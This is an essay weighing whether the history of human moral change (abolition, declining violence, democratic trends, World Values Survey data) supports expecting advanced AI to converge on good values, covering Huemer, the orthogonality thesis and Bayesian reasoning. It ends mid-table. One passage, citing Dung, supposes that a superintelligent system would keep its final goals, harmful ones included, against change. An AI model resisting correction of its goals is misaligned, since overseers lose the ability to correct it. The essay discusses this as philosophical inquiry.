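# How much moral history should change beliefs about whether AI values will converge

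## The argument from moral history to AI values

The argument from moral history uses the past of human societies to draw conclusions about the likely values of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Over the last few centuries, many societies gave up slavery, judicial torture and laws that ranked people by race or sex, and most people who live in those societies now regard the changes as improvements. Some people take the changes as a sign that thinking beings who reflect for long enough tend to adopt good values. If so, an AI system that reflected better than any human might also adopt good values, whatever goals it started with. This matters because a very capable system with bad aims could do enormous harm, and such systems would be rarer if reflection tended to lead to good aims.

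In steps, the inference runs like this:

1. Human values have moved in one direction over recent centuries.
2. That direction is good.
3. The best explanation of the movement is that reflection finds good values.
4. Reflection would do the same in minds of other kinds.
5. So advanced AI will probably converge on good values.

Historians can check step 1 against evidence such as dates of abolition and rates of killing. Step 2 is a moral judgement, made by people who grew up with the values that won. Someone can accept both and still think that wars or wealth, rather than reflection (step 3), caused the change. Someone can also accept all three claims about humans and doubt step 4, which generalises from a single species. History supports the conclusion only to the extent that all four steps hold, so one weak step is enough to undermine that support.

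Michael Huemer (2016) defends the first three steps in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*. He uses "liberalism" to mean a broad outlook that recognises the moral equality of persons, respects the dignity of the individual and opposes gratuitous coercion and violence. He argues that the long shift toward this outlook (the liberalisation trend) is best explained by moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. His argument is about human beings, and others have extended it to machines.

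That extension appears mostly in informal discussion, and some online forum contributors use slavery as their test case. An early draft of *General Purpose Intelligence*, by Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued against the instinctive thought that "if the AI were so smart, it would figure out the right morality". The later version says that the belief that intelligent beings would necessarily behave morally is surprisingly common. Its academic examples, from A. Kornai and M. Waser, rest on moral theory, not history. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* reaches a similar but more cautious conclusion, that even if AIs miss the right answers to important moral questions, they will probably come closer than humans do. It also argues from philosophy rather than history, on the grounds that philosophy needs no contact with the physical world, so AIs could make quick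 progress in it.

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill consider whether past moral progress is a reason to expect that most people with power will come to see and pursue the good. They call this "at best only a weak argument".

### The orthogonality thesis and its two forms

The usual reply to anyone who expects intelligent machines to be good is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) formulates it as the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. Intelligence here means roughly instrumental rationality, or skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, not as a step toward something else. An AI's only final goal could be to count the grains of sand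 on Boracay or to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom allows for a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system could not hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent agent with an urgent wish to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

Armstrong defends a narrower version, which concerns only which agents can exist. He claims that highly intelligent agents can have more or less any final goal, so long as the goal is simple enough to work with and makes no reference to the agent's own intelligence. If this were false, he argues, there would have to be some goal that no efficient algorithm in the real world could have. A human society with a million years, huge resources and a strong desire to build an efficient algorithm with that goal would have to fail, as would every possible scheme of reinforcement learning (training by reward) and every evolutionary pressure.

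These claims about what is possible make up the possibility form of the thesis. Bostrom notes in a footnote that even if a combination is logically possible, it does not follow that anyone could easily build it. Worry about AI usually depends on the stronger probability form, that the AI systems people build may well combine great intelligence with bad or alien goals.

The wording in this literature makes it easy to confuse the two forms. For agents that humans could build, Armstrong falls back on the claim that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on final goals. This could mean either that few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible, or that intelligence gives almost no clue about which goals to expect. An argument about existence cannot establish the second reading. Bostrom also remarks in passing that an AI with a simple goal, such as making paperclips, would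 be easier to create than one with human-like values. That is a claim about probability, and it needs its own evidence, drawn from how developers build and train their systems.

Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, and very few genomes produce a working wing. Yet aircraft are common and flight evolved more than once, because engineers aimed for flight and natural selection favored it. They use this analogy to discuss good futures, but it also applies to goals. Even if good goals are a tiny fraction of possible goals, some process may reliably lead to them.

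A historical trend in the values of whole societies hardly affects the possibility form, because a single clever agent with a bad final goal is enough to show that intelligence at that level does not exclude such goals. History has plenty of candidates. Armstrong's list of scientists includes Philipp Lenard, a Nobel laureate and committed Nazi, and Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's wartime biological experiments on prisoners.

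If history made moral realism more credible, it might indirectly support the idea that anyone who grasps a moral truth is moved to act on it. The essay *the domain of orthogonality* says that a large part of Bostrom's graph would be empty if this idea were true. Bostrom replies that an agent could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty a full grasp of moral truth requires, or could have a standing desire strong enough to override what it grasped. Someone persuaded of realism by history would therefore still need to show that sufficient intelligence always brings a grasp of moral truth, and that this grasp always motivates strongly enough to override other desires. The abolition of slavery provides little evidence for either claim.

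The probability form is more vulnerable to this argument because it concerns what tends to happen, and a trend is evidence of that. If reflection moved many societies from different starting points toward the same good values, that is some reason to expect it to have a similar effect on AI systems that reflect. How strong a reason depends on why the societies changed and how much AI systems resemble people.

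In his early draft, Armstrong also argued against convergence, but in a very strong form, in which all superintelligences designed by humans would end up with one of a small set of goals. He pointed out that designers who wanted some other goal would foresee the drift and try to prevent it, so convergence would have to happen despite their efforts almost every time. This seems right against the strong claim, but it is much weaker against the claim that most systems would converge, because few developers set out to build a machine with bad goals.

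### Three things called convergence

"Converge" in step 5 can mean at least three things. Minds may come to hold the same moral beliefs. They may come to have the same motives, so that they act alike even when that requires sacrifice. Or they may come to agree on a correct view of what is good. Moorhouse and MacAskill combine all three in "widespread, accurate, and motivational" convergence. AI value convergence similarly requires that advanced systems with different starting goals come to hold the same good values and act on them.

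People often fail to act on their moral beliefs, as when they believe that they ought to give more to charity but do not. Philosophers disagree about how to describe such people. Internalists hold that a sincere moral judgement always carries some motivation, while externalists think that someone can make the judgement and remain unmoved. If internalism is true, shared moral beliefs are more likely to lead to shared conduct. But Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even then, people who suspect that a moral truth would move them to act against their own interests can avoid learning it.

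The gap between moral judgement and action could be wider for AI. The philosopher Leonard Dung points out in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* that changing a goal is usually bad from the standpoint of that goal. A football player who wants his team to win has a reason not to start supporting the opponents. By the same reasoning, a superintelligent system would usually keep its final goals, including harmful ones, however good its moral judgement.

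Moorhouse and MacAskill also require a particular motivation, the wish to do what is good, whatever that turns out to be. An abolitionist might hate slavery but have no interest in what further reflection would show about, say, animals. Her cause is good, but she would not keep reflecting and accept whatever she concluded, as step 5 requires of AI systems.

Agreement can also be sincere, strongly motivated and wrong, as when a whole population shares a mistaken ideology and acts on it. And some agreement is only about means. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals would want many of the same things as means to those goals, such as their own survival. Moorhouse and MacAskill similarly observe that people who think well-being consists in pleasure and people who think it consists in satisfied preferences both value health, because health serves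 either. Such agreement is little evidence of what the parties would pursue once they had all the health and wealth they could use.

Laws and customs make up much of the evidence from moral history, but they do not reliably show what people believed or what motivated them. A law against slavery is good evidence of what a state came to enforce, weaker evidence of what former slaveholders came to believe, and even weaker evidence of what would have motivated them without enforcement.

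### Four hypotheses and a rule for weighing them

Step 3 claims the *best* explanation, so it stands or falls by comparison with others. Four hypotheses cover most of the ground.

| Hypothesis | Why values changed | What follows for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence for all minds | Reflection draws any sufficiently capable mind toward the same good values. | AI systems that reflect feel the same pull. |
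| Convergence among humans only | Reflection draws humans together because they share a nature. | There is no such pull, unless AI systems acquire the relevant part of that nature. |
| Selection and victory | The holders of some values won wars, grew faster or found imitators, whether or not the values were good. | The values that spread among AI systems are those that help their holders to spread. |
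| Prosperity and self-interest | People grew richer and safer, and the oppressed gained the power to press their interests. | Much depends on the circumstances of AI systems and on who holds power over them. |

Bostrom's picture of possible minds gives a reason to separate the two convergence hypotheses. He describes human minds as a small, fairly tight cluster in the space of all possible minds, with the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill as close neighbours. Minds in the same cluster might well converge for reasons that don't apply to minds outside it. Moorhouse and MacAskill also separate the two hypotheses, though they find convergence among humans alone less plausible than either convergence among nearly all kinds of beings or convergence among almost none.

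Moral realism fits best with the view that the values of all minds will converge, but the two claims are different. There could be moral truths that many capable minds never find, or find and ignore.

The hypotheses can also each be partly true. For example, an army may spread abroad an idea that someone first reached by reflection. It helps to read each hypothesis as a claim about the main cause, which makes them competing explanations.

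Bayes' rule then gives a way of keeping score. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the observed evidence if that hypothesis is true. Divide the likelihood under one hypothesis by the likelihood under another and the result is the likelihood ratio, which measures how far the evidence favours the first over the second. In odds form the rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

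The prior odds are the odds before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after. As an illustration, suppose someone initially thinks convergence for all minds is a quarter as probable as selection and victory, so the prior odds are 1 to 4. If the historical evidence is twice as probable under convergence for all minds as under selection and victory, the ratio is 2, and the posterior odds are 2 to 4, or 1 to 2. If these were the only two hypotheses, the probability of convergence would rise from 20% to about 33%. This person would still think convergence less likely than selection and victory, even though the evidence favoured it.

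The rule is stricter than an appeal to the best explanation because it requires checking how well rival explanations predict the evidence. Huemer explains in a footnote that one fact raises the probability of another when the second is more probable given the first than otherwise. That amounts to a likelihood ratio above 1, and how far above depends on what the alternatives predict. When two hypotheses predict the evidence equally well, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, however striking the evidence is. The ratio is close to 1 for the two convergence hypotheses when all the evidence is about humans.

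The wording of the evidence also matters. "Values have improved" already includes step 2, so using it in the rule treats a moral judgement as an observation. The claim that slavery went from widely accepted to illegal in every country within a few centuries has a probability under all four hypotheses, and people can check it without deciding whether the change was good.

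## What the historical record shows

In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, Huemer claims that attitudes have moved in the liberal direction on war and murder, torture and execution, slavery, racism and sexism, democracy, and decolonisation. He also claims that this trend has lasted for millennia, sped up in the last two centuries and affected virtually every country. He finds it difficult to think of an issue on which attitudes have moved the other way. Most of his data come from sources published in 2014 or earlier, and a lot has happened since then on some of these topics.

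### Violence, slavery and legal inequality

The murder rate is the clearest number on the list. According to Huemer, Europe had about 35 murders a year for every 100,000 people in 1300 and has about 3 today. The early figure must be an estimate, because nobody was counting Europe's population in 1300. Part of the fall could also reflect better medicine rather than fewer attacks, since doctors can now save people whose wounds would have killed them in the Middle Ages. Still, these errors would have to be enormous to cancel a drop of more than 90%.

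The estimates for prehistory are much more open to dispute. Huemer reports that in what he calls primitive societies, 10% to 30% of all deaths are killings, mostly of men in war. His evidence is estimates for seven societies that anthropologists studied in modern times and for sixteen archaeological sites where researchers checked human remains for signs of killing. Sixteen sites are a small sample of a very long period and may not be typical. The estimates will be too high if archaeologists are more likely to examine and write up sites with obvious signs of violence, and too low if many fatal wounds leave no mark on bone. The seven modern societies may not resemble prehistoric ones either. Huemer compares both groups with Europe and the United States in the twentieth century, which leaves out most of the modern world. The comparison may well point in the right direction, but it is much weaker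 evidence than the European murder figures, and the idea of a decline over millennia depends heavily on it.

All these numbers describe conduct. Huemer uses examples as evidence of attitudes. In 1804, US Vice President Aaron Burr killed former Treasury Secretary Alexander Hamilton in a duel over disparaging remarks. Friedrich Nietzsche, Henry Adams and Émile Zola all wrote in praise of war. These examples show what respected men could once do or say in public, but not how many people agreed with them.

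Slavery is the strongest item on the list because its outcome is the most complete. Aristotle described the capture of slaves as a kind of hunting or war, and a passage in Exodus exempts a master from punishment if the slave he has beaten gets up after a day or two. Over the past two hundred years, one country after another abolished slavery (Huemer gives dates for 49), and it is now illegal everywhere. This evidence concerns law, and people can still hold others in bondage illegally.

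Huemer gives examples of executions but no rates. Medieval capital crimes included stealing cabbages and talking back to one's parents, and the methods included boiling and sawing. He also says that Europe and most of the world have abolished torture over the past four hundred years, but recent data make this look less secure. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), the yearly assessment from the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, found that freedom from torture got substantially worse in 33 countries between 2015 and 2025. This was the first time the indicator was among the twenty with the most widespread declines. The two claims can both be true, because Huemer's main example is torture as an accepted method of investigation, while the report describes governments that use it to suppress their opponents. But a state that still tortures people after outlawing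 torture has not changed its values very much.

The evidence on racism and sexism is again mostly about law. Women began to gain the vote in large numbers around 1920. (Huemer dates each country from the first election of any kind in which women could vote, which is a generous test.) Earlier societies had barred women from most professions. In the United States, laws that required separate schools, restrooms and drinking fountains for Black citizens lasted until the 1960s, and proposing them now would end a politician's career. By the measures that Nord and colleagues use, American civil rights and equality before the law were at their lowest level in 60 years in 2025. They add that the situation is fundamentally different from the civil rights era, so the score is not a sign that segregation has returned, but it does show that legal equality can decline in a country where the trend once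 looked settled.

The British and French empires broke up in the twentieth century, and nearly all the peoples they had conquered regained independence. Some fought bloody wars for it, while India relied on non-violent protest. Huemer says that Britain had the power to keep its empire but also had a conscience, which is a contested kind of explanation. The observation itself is only that the empires ended and that few leaders now boast of conquest as Alexander could.

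### Democracy since Huemer's data ended

No country in 1800 was a democracy by modern standards. By the time Huemer wrote, about half of all countries were democracies, and roughly as many had become democracies in the previous twenty years as in the two centuries before. He concluded that democracy "appears poised to take over the globe". His figures came from a 2011 edition of the Polity dataset, which scores each country's political system, and he counted countries scoring 6 or more as democracies.

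That turned out to be close to the top. The V-Dem Institute rates countries from 0 to 1 on its Liberal Democracy Index, which combines free and fair elections with checks on the executive, civil liberties and the rule of law. It also sorts countries into types, including electoral democracies, which have free elections, and liberal democracies, which also have the checks and liberties. The figures below are from Nord and colleagues.

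| Measure | Peak | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of democracies, electoral and liberal | 95 (2016) | 87 |
| Number of liberal democracies | 45 (2009) | 31 |
| Average index score, all countries counted equally | 0.41 (2012) | 10% below the peak, back to the 1995 level |
| Average index score, weighted by population | 0.39 (2003) | 30% below the peak, back to the 1978 level |
| Average index score, weighted by size of economy | 0.60 (2000) | more than 36% below the peak, the lowest in over 50 years |

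The size of the decline depends heavily on the measure. Autocracies now outnumber democracies by 92 to 87, but some countries are so close to the line that the true number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95. Democracies are still about half of all countries, much as Huemer found with a different dataset, so by this count democracy has stalled and slipped a little. The average democracy score, counting all countries equally, has also fallen only modestly, though the fall has been statistically significant since 2020.

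Democracy's record looks much worse when people are counted instead of countries. Autocracies held 50% of the world's population in 2005 and 74% in 2025. Our World in Data puts the number of people with democratic rights at 3.9 billion in 2016 and 2.2 billion in 2025. These figures use V-Dem's classification of regimes, so they are not an independent check, and most of the drop comes from the single judgement that India, with 1.4 billion people, is no longer a democracy. Counting each country once makes sense for measuring how many societies separately arrived at democracy, but India should count for a lot if the question is how many people live under it.

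The decline is also continuing. Nord and colleagues found 44 countries becoming more autocratic in 2025 and only 18 becoming more democratic. They describe the present wave as longer, wider and deeper than the one in the 1930s. But there were only 36 democracies in 1975, and democracy grew again after both earlier waves of reversal in the twentieth century. The long-run direction Huemer describes has therefore held so far, but the record contradicts his expectation that democracy was about to spread everywhere and the idea that the trend only ever speeds up.

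Regimes are also an imperfect guide to values. A president can dismantle the courts without any change in what most citizens believe. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out in Forethought's essay that most non-democracies now pretend to be democratic, which would have looked bizarre two hundred years ago. The most common type of regime worldwide is the electoral autocracy, where several parties compete in elections that are not free or fair. The ideal of democracy may have spread further than the practice, or rulers may just have found elections useful.

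Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest other possible reversals, including the huge rise in imprisonment and, from a utilitarian point of view, the growth of factory farming. They accept that all their cases are disputable. Imprisonment is the most difficult case for Huemer because he defines liberalism partly as opposition to gratuitous coercion, though the size of the difficulty depends on how much of the imprisonment is gratuitous.

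### What the World Values Survey measures

Since 1981, the World Values Survey has provided more direct evidence of what people think. Its interviewers have questioned people around the world in seven rounds, with a new representative sample from each country each time, so the survey tracks countries rather than individuals. Respondents rate, for instance, how justifiable they find divorce or abortion on a scale from 1 to 10, and choose up to five qualities that children should learn at home.

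The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found that countries' values differ largely along two dimensions. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values and reflects how important religion is in a society. The other runs from survival to self-expression values and reflects how freely people plan their lives without regard to obligations to kin. Inglehart and Welzel plot every society on a map with these two axes. *New World Values Survey* (2023), a press release from Welzel's university, Leuphana, describes a version with 111 societies. Egypt, Morocco and Qatar are near the traditional and survival corner, and Sweden, Denmark and Norway are near the secular-rational and self-expression corner.

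The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) reports that societies as a whole have moved toward secular and self-expression values, especially as they became richer and better educated, while the positions of countries relative to one another have been "astoundingly stable". The announcement calls the overall movement an "emancipatory moral progression", which adds a moral judgement to the finding that people in many countries now put less weight on religion and more on individual choice.

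The two findings leave open whether countries are converging, because countries can all move in the same direction and keep the same order while the distances between them shrink, stay the same or grow.

### The growing gap between countries

Jackson and Medvedev measured those distances in a 2024 study, which the economist Robin Hanson discusses in a blog post, *World Value Drift*. They used the answers of 406,185 people in the 76 countries that took part in at least two rounds between 1981 and 2022, and kept the 40 questions about values that interviewers asked in all seven rounds. For each question, they put every country's average answer on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated the standard deviation across countries, which is roughly how far a typical country is from the mean. If values were converging, this number should have fallen from round to round.

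Averaged over all 40 questions, the standard deviation between countries grew by about 0.004 per round (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.005). The total increase was small, about 0.024 over the whole period on a scale of length 1. Countries moved apart on 27 of the 40 questions.

Some individual changes were far larger. Between the first and last rounds, the spread in views grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94% on prostitution, 61% on euthanasia, and 42% on the importance of obedience in children. These questions all bear on what Welzel calls emancipative values, which favour individual freedom over obedience to the group. The more closely a question related to emancipative values, the faster countries tended to move apart on it (a correlation of 0.54). There was no significant correlation for secular values.

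The main cause was a growing gap between rich Western countries and the rest. Average support for emancipative values rose in Europe, Oceania and the Americas and stayed about the same in Asia and Africa. Some countries moved in opposite directions. The share of Australians who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% when interviewers first asked to 18% in the latest survey, while the share of Pakistanis rose from 32% to 49%. Values did converge somewhat among neighbouring countries.

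The large percentages need some care because the early rounds covered far fewer countries than the later ones, and adding different countries could widen the spread even if nobody changed their mind. Jackson and Medvedev checked for this by looking at the 33 countries with data for the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. Those countries were further from the global midpoint in both later decades than in the 1990s, but the 2000s and 2010s did not differ significantly. So the widening is probably real, and it seems to have slowed.

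Kaasa and Minkov reached a more mixed result in *Are the World's National Cultures Becoming More Similar?* (2020). They compared about 28,000 respondents from 1995–1998 with about 30,000 from 2010–2014, in 18 countries chosen to represent the world's cultures in a balanced way. They found a global shift toward the traits of rich, individualist Western countries, and convergence on the qualities that parents want in their children. But traits changed in different ways, and countries changed at different speeds. Jackson and Medvedev's study covers many more countries and a longer period, so it deserves more weight on the overall pattern. The disagreement still suggests that the answer depends on which countries and questions researchers include.

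Neither study directly tests Huemer's claims about slavery or conquest. The widest new gaps are on questions about sex, family and death. Nearly everyone could agree that slavery is wrong while countries drift apart on divorce.

One of Jackson and Medvedev's results does support Huemer. He argues that the changes on his list fit together because they all express equal respect for the dignity of persons. A sceptic could reply that he picked the changes, and that anyone who picks liberal changes will end up with a coherent list. But Jackson and Medvedev did not select their questions in that way, and a single statistical factor, closely tied to emancipative values, accounted for about 65% of the variation between countries. Countries that are permissive on one issue tend to be permissive on others. This is coherence across countries, not over time, but it makes it harder to dismiss the coherence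 of Huemer's list as an effect of his selection.

### Change is not the same as convergence

In *Testing Moral Progress*, his reply to Huemer, Hanson says the record shows "change, not convergence". To him, convergence means that opinions vary less between people or societies, and it isn't obvious to him that they vary less now than they did thousands of years ago.

Suppose researchers score five countries from 0 to 100 on support for individual freedom at two dates. The table gives invented scores for the first date and for two possible outcomes at the second.

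| Country | First date | Second date, gaps widen | Second date, gaps close |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 22 | 40 |
| B | 30 | 36 | 45 |
| C | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| D | 50 | 64 | 55 |
| E | 60 | 78 | 60 |
| Mean | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Standard deviation | 14.1 | 19.8 | 7.1 |

The mean rises by 10 points in both outcomes. In the first, every country becomes more liberal, but the standard deviation grows by 40%. The countries converge only in the second. Someone who looked only at the average, or only at whether each country became more liberal, could easily mistake the first outcome for convergence.

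Real countries can behave like those in the first outcome. In Jackson and Medvedev's data, the score for how justifiable people find homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong between about 2000 and 2020. Both places became more tolerant, but the gap between them grew from 0.20 to 0.30.

Huemer's own figures on democracy also show that the average moved a long way while disagreement grew. If there were no democracies in 1800, governments did not differ on this point at all. Now about half of all countries are democracies, which is as divided as countries can be on a yes-or-no question.

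However, a growing spread does not rule out convergence later. Some countries abolished slavery before others, which widened the differences between them until the rest followed. If some societies change their values earlier than others but all change in the same direction, the spread will first rise and then fall. The present gap over emancipative values could follow this pattern, or it could last. Forty years of surveys are too few to tell, and nobody can calculate the very long-run trend that Hanson asks about because there are no opinion surveys from the ancient world.

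The closest human parallel to AI value convergence is societies' values becoming more similar. A shift in the average of those values across societies is a much looser parallel.

### The evidence for a fair test

A fair test of the four hypotheses has to use the awkward parts of the record as well as the impressive ones. That evidence comes to this:

- Over the last few centuries, laws and practices on most of Huemer's topics moved toward equal standing and less violence. Abolition and the fall in European murder are the firmest cases, and the claims about prehistory are the least firm.
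- Some changes reached every country, as the legal abolition of slavery did. Others, such as democracy, reached about half.
- Attitudes on different issues tend to go together, both in Huemer's list and in survey answers.
- There have been serious reversals, including three waves of democratic decline since the early twentieth century and the recent spread of political torture.
- Countries still disagree widely, and on sex, family and individual choice they disagree more than they did in the 1980s.

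## How convergence on moral truth would produce the record

If people can detect moral truths, they have mostly done it badly. Slavery was normal for thousands of years, and some of the leading thinkers of the time defended it. Anyone who thinks that moral truth shaped history therefore has to explain the long error as well as the recent improvement. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, Huemer tries to do this by assuming only that, at any given time, a few people judge some moral questions slightly more accurately than those around them.

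### Weak insight and slow reform

Huemer thinks the general capacity that gives people a priori knowledge (knowledge that doesn't rest on observation, such as mathematics) can also produce some true moral beliefs. But emotions, desires, evolved inclinations and upbringing also influence moral beliefs, and they often override this capacity. Culture affects what seems obvious, so people find it much easier to depart slightly from the norms around them than radically. They also differ in how biased they are and in how well they judge moral questions.

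When a society's norms are badly wrong, a few people notice some of the errors and argue for norms that are better but not very different. Huemer's example is John Locke, whose *Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689) argued against persecuting members of other religions. Locke refused to tolerate atheists, because he thought nothing could bind them to their promises. Once people had accepted toleration for every religion, the next reformers could argue for including atheists. Over several centuries, such steps could take a society from horrific values to decent ones without anyone foreseeing the whole change.

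This makes the hypothesis hard to refute with psychology. The mechanism would still work even if nearly everyone's moral beliefs came almost entirely from genes and culture, as long as the other influences did not consistently push harder in the opposite direction.

The weakest part of Huemer's account is its explanation of why reformers win. He says that they tend to be more rational than defenders of the status quo, so they come across better in debate, and that reflective people are more likely to become authors, professors or political leaders. But influential people can spread bad ideas just as effectively. Many educated reformers of the early twentieth century campaigned for eugenics. Influential people also often have the most to lose from equality. When Huemer argues that wealth doesn't explain liberal values, he himself notes that the aristocrats of the past were usually the ones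 oppressing everyone else.

The mechanism also assumes that people did wrong because they did not realize it was wrong. A forum post, *Does Moral Philosophy Drive Moral Progress?*, raises the worry that humanity "just regularly and knowingly does the wrong thing". If many slaveholders knew that slavery was wrong, its abolition reflected a change in what people could get away with more than a moral discovery.

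Huemer argues that a moral truth can explain events even though injustice is not a force that acts on lawmakers, because an explanation can work by making an event predictable. If moral beliefs tend to become more accurate and slavery is unjust, people will probably come to see it as unjust. People tend to abolish what they generally regard as seriously unjust, so they will probably abolish slavery. He adds that mathematical facts don't cause anything either, yet people know many of them.

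This shows that the hypothesis is coherent, but the hypothesis predicts a liberal trend only if liberal values are the true ones. A moral realist who had never seen the historical record might have expected some other outlook to be true. Someone who would have given liberalism an even chance of being true must roughly halve the likelihood of the observed trend under the hypothesis. Huemer answers that liberalism's parts fit together, which should make it a strong candidate in anyone's view.

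### Why coincidence is a poor explanation

Huemer gives three reasons for denying that the trend is a random walk, in which each step is as likely to go one way as the other. The changes on many separate issues all fit one ethical outlook, have gone in the same direction for centuries, and have affected nearly all societies.

Huemer uses these reasons against historians who explain each change separately. Abraham Lincoln's Emancipation Proclamation, for example, was partly a war measure. It raised the morale of Union troops and encouraged slaves in the Confederate states to escape. That may explain why most American slaves became free when they did, but other countries abolished slavery without a civil war. Huemer thinks it would be a great coincidence if each country had its own unrelated reason, and a greater one if unrelated causes had also produced women's suffrage and turned people against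 torture.

Huemer's summary lists nine topics, from war to colonisation. If attitudes on each had moved independently, with an even chance of becoming more liberal, the chance of all nine doing so would be 1 in 512. That is a good reason to reject the idea that the changes were independent and random, but it doesn't help to identify their cause. If a single cause moved all nine, they should count as roughly one change. Countries that copy or conquer each other don't provide independent evidence either. So the three reasons favour some common cause over coincidence, and moral truth is only one candidate.

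Huemer favours truth over the other explanations because, he argues, liberal beliefs don't look like products of bias. We would expect both evolution and culture to make people favour their own group and admire successful violence, but belief in moral equality opposes both tendencies. Attitudes to adultery have changed similarly. It was grounds for execution in traditional Jewish, Christian and Islamic doctrine, while people today treat it as grounds for divorce. Evolution easily explains the old severity, because a man whose wife was unfaithful might spend his resources on another man's child.

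This is some evidence for reflection, since reflection is one way to overcome a bias. But people can also lose a bias because they acquire a different interest. Most people at the bottom of a hierarchy would want equality even if they had never reflected on morality.

### The comparison with science

Critics of moral realism often say that if there were moral facts, people would agree about them more. Huemer answers by looking at fields where everyone accepts there are facts. Early societies disagreed wildly about nature. In one ancient Egyptian account, the Earth was the child of Sky and Moisture, and in an Iroquois account, the continents formed when a muskrat piled mud on a turtle's back. Theories then became subtler and more technical. Finally, societies slowly converged as they encountered the better theories and the evidence for them, though this convergence is still incomplete. Huemer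 finds the same three stages in ethics.

The comparison works well as a defence because it shows that there can be facts to find despite early disagreement. It is weaker as positive evidence. Growing complexity is a poor sign of truth, since astrology also became very technical. Convergence is a better sign, but the survey evidence shows that countries have recently moved apart on many moral questions. Scientific convergence also has a known cause, since astronomers in Egypt and Japan can check the same measurements. Governments can converge on a moral question without any such check, for example when one bans slavery because a stronger country demands it.

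In *Moral Teleology* (2023), Hanno Sauer argues that comparing morality with physics counts against moral realism. Only a small group of people understand the best theories in physics, and most people in history have had quite different beliefs about how the world works. If morality were a similar body of facts, moral experts should have discovered things that ordinary people didn't know, but he thinks they have discovered very little. He also argues that people everywhere already share the same basic values, so there is no convergence for realism to explain.

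Sauer may be right about very general values such as fairness. But a slaveholder and an abolitionist can both value fairness and still disagree about who is entitled to it, and Huemer wants to explain why that disagreement disappeared.

### Reasoning, unrest and self-interest

A person could accept much of this story without believing that people intuit abstract moral truths. The philosopher Peter Singer gives reasoning the main role in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). Humans evolved to care about their relatives and their group. But when members of a group argue about how to behave, each has to offer reasons the others can accept, and "because it benefits me" will not persuade them. Once people are used to giving impartial reasons within the group, it becomes hard to justify applying those reasons only to its members. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator, because those who step on can't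 tell in advance how far it will take them.

Sauer describes more exactly how such an argument works. Caring only for one's own tribe is logically consistent until people say why their own members matter, for instance because they can suffer or reason, and then find that outsiders can too. The argument therefore depends on a wish to be consistent, a factual discovery about outsiders, and some concern to begin with. If reasoning only extends sympathies that humans already have, the account supports convergence only among humans, because a mind without those sympathies would have nothing to extend.

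Other philosophers, called moral naturalists, identify moral facts with ordinary facts about people and societies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* contrasts this position with non-naturalism, which treats moral facts as a distinct kind, neither natural nor supernatural. A naturalist can say that moral facts affect history the way facts about hunger or disease do.

Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) equates moral rightness with what people would rationally approve if they had full and vivid information and counted everyone's interests equally. A society that ignores some group's interests departs from this standard and so creates a potential for unrest. Unrest may not break out for a long time, because the group may be scattered, face overwhelming repression, or have learned to accept its position. But if its members gain resources or see that change is possible,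 they may press for better treatment. Their discontent can begin before anybody believes the society is unjust, and may lead people to that belief. Railton's examples include rebellions against feudalism and campaigns for voting rights and collective bargaining.

In *How Moral Facts Cause Moral Progress*, Luco (2019) argues that moral facts plausibly caused some moral progress. He takes moral facts to be facts about what impartially promotes well-being among people in a social dilemma, where everyone does better if all cooperate but each is tempted not to. He argues that this causal claim fits what researchers know about the evolution of moral thinking and about mass political movements.

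Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, goes further and reduces moral truths to truths about what best serves people's own ends. He was answering Nathan Cofnas, who attributes the liberal trend to self-interest and empathy and concludes that it is no evidence for moral truth. Arvan replies that if morality *is* enlightened self-interest, then people who became more liberal for the reasons Cofnas gives were discovering moral truth. The oppressed gain from equality, and in the long run their resistance makes oppression harmful to the oppressors too.

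Arvan describes several ways self-interest might lead to liberal values. David Gauthier argues that people who compete for scarce goods need a cooperative agreement, and that others will freely accept only a fair one. Arvan's own theory starts from uncertainty about the future. It holds that breaking norms against killing or theft often ends in disaster for the offender, so prudent people avoid the risk and come to treat others fairly. In Peter Vanderschraaf's models, people bargain repeatedly and learn from the results, and the conventions they reach cluster around equal division. Arvan says that because these mechanisms differ, historical evidence could support one over another.

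He concedes that some tyrants and slaveholders may benefit from oppression for their whole lives. This is a serious concession in a theory that derives morality from self-interest, because it leaves unclear whether such people have any reason to stop.

Railton's and Arvan's mechanisms largely coincide with the prosperity and self-interest hypothesis. They predict almost the same history as that hypothesis does, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the historical record is weak evidence for convergence on truth over that hypothesis. Railton and Arvan add a claim about what morality is. In Arvan's version, moral truth depends on what people want, so his view is not moral realism in Huemer's sense.

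A more modest kind of learning requires no theory of moral facts. *It's Only Natural! Moral Progress Through Denaturalization* describes progress that happens when people judge more accurately what a society would lose by abandoning an existing institution. Someone who thinks that an economy can't function without slaves may change their mind after seeing one that does, and so learn a fact about economics rather than morality.

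### Pace, order and reversals

The accounts lead to different expectations about the details of history. Railton states several of his predictions directly, but many of the other entries in the table are inferences from the proposed mechanisms.

| Account | Pace | Order | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
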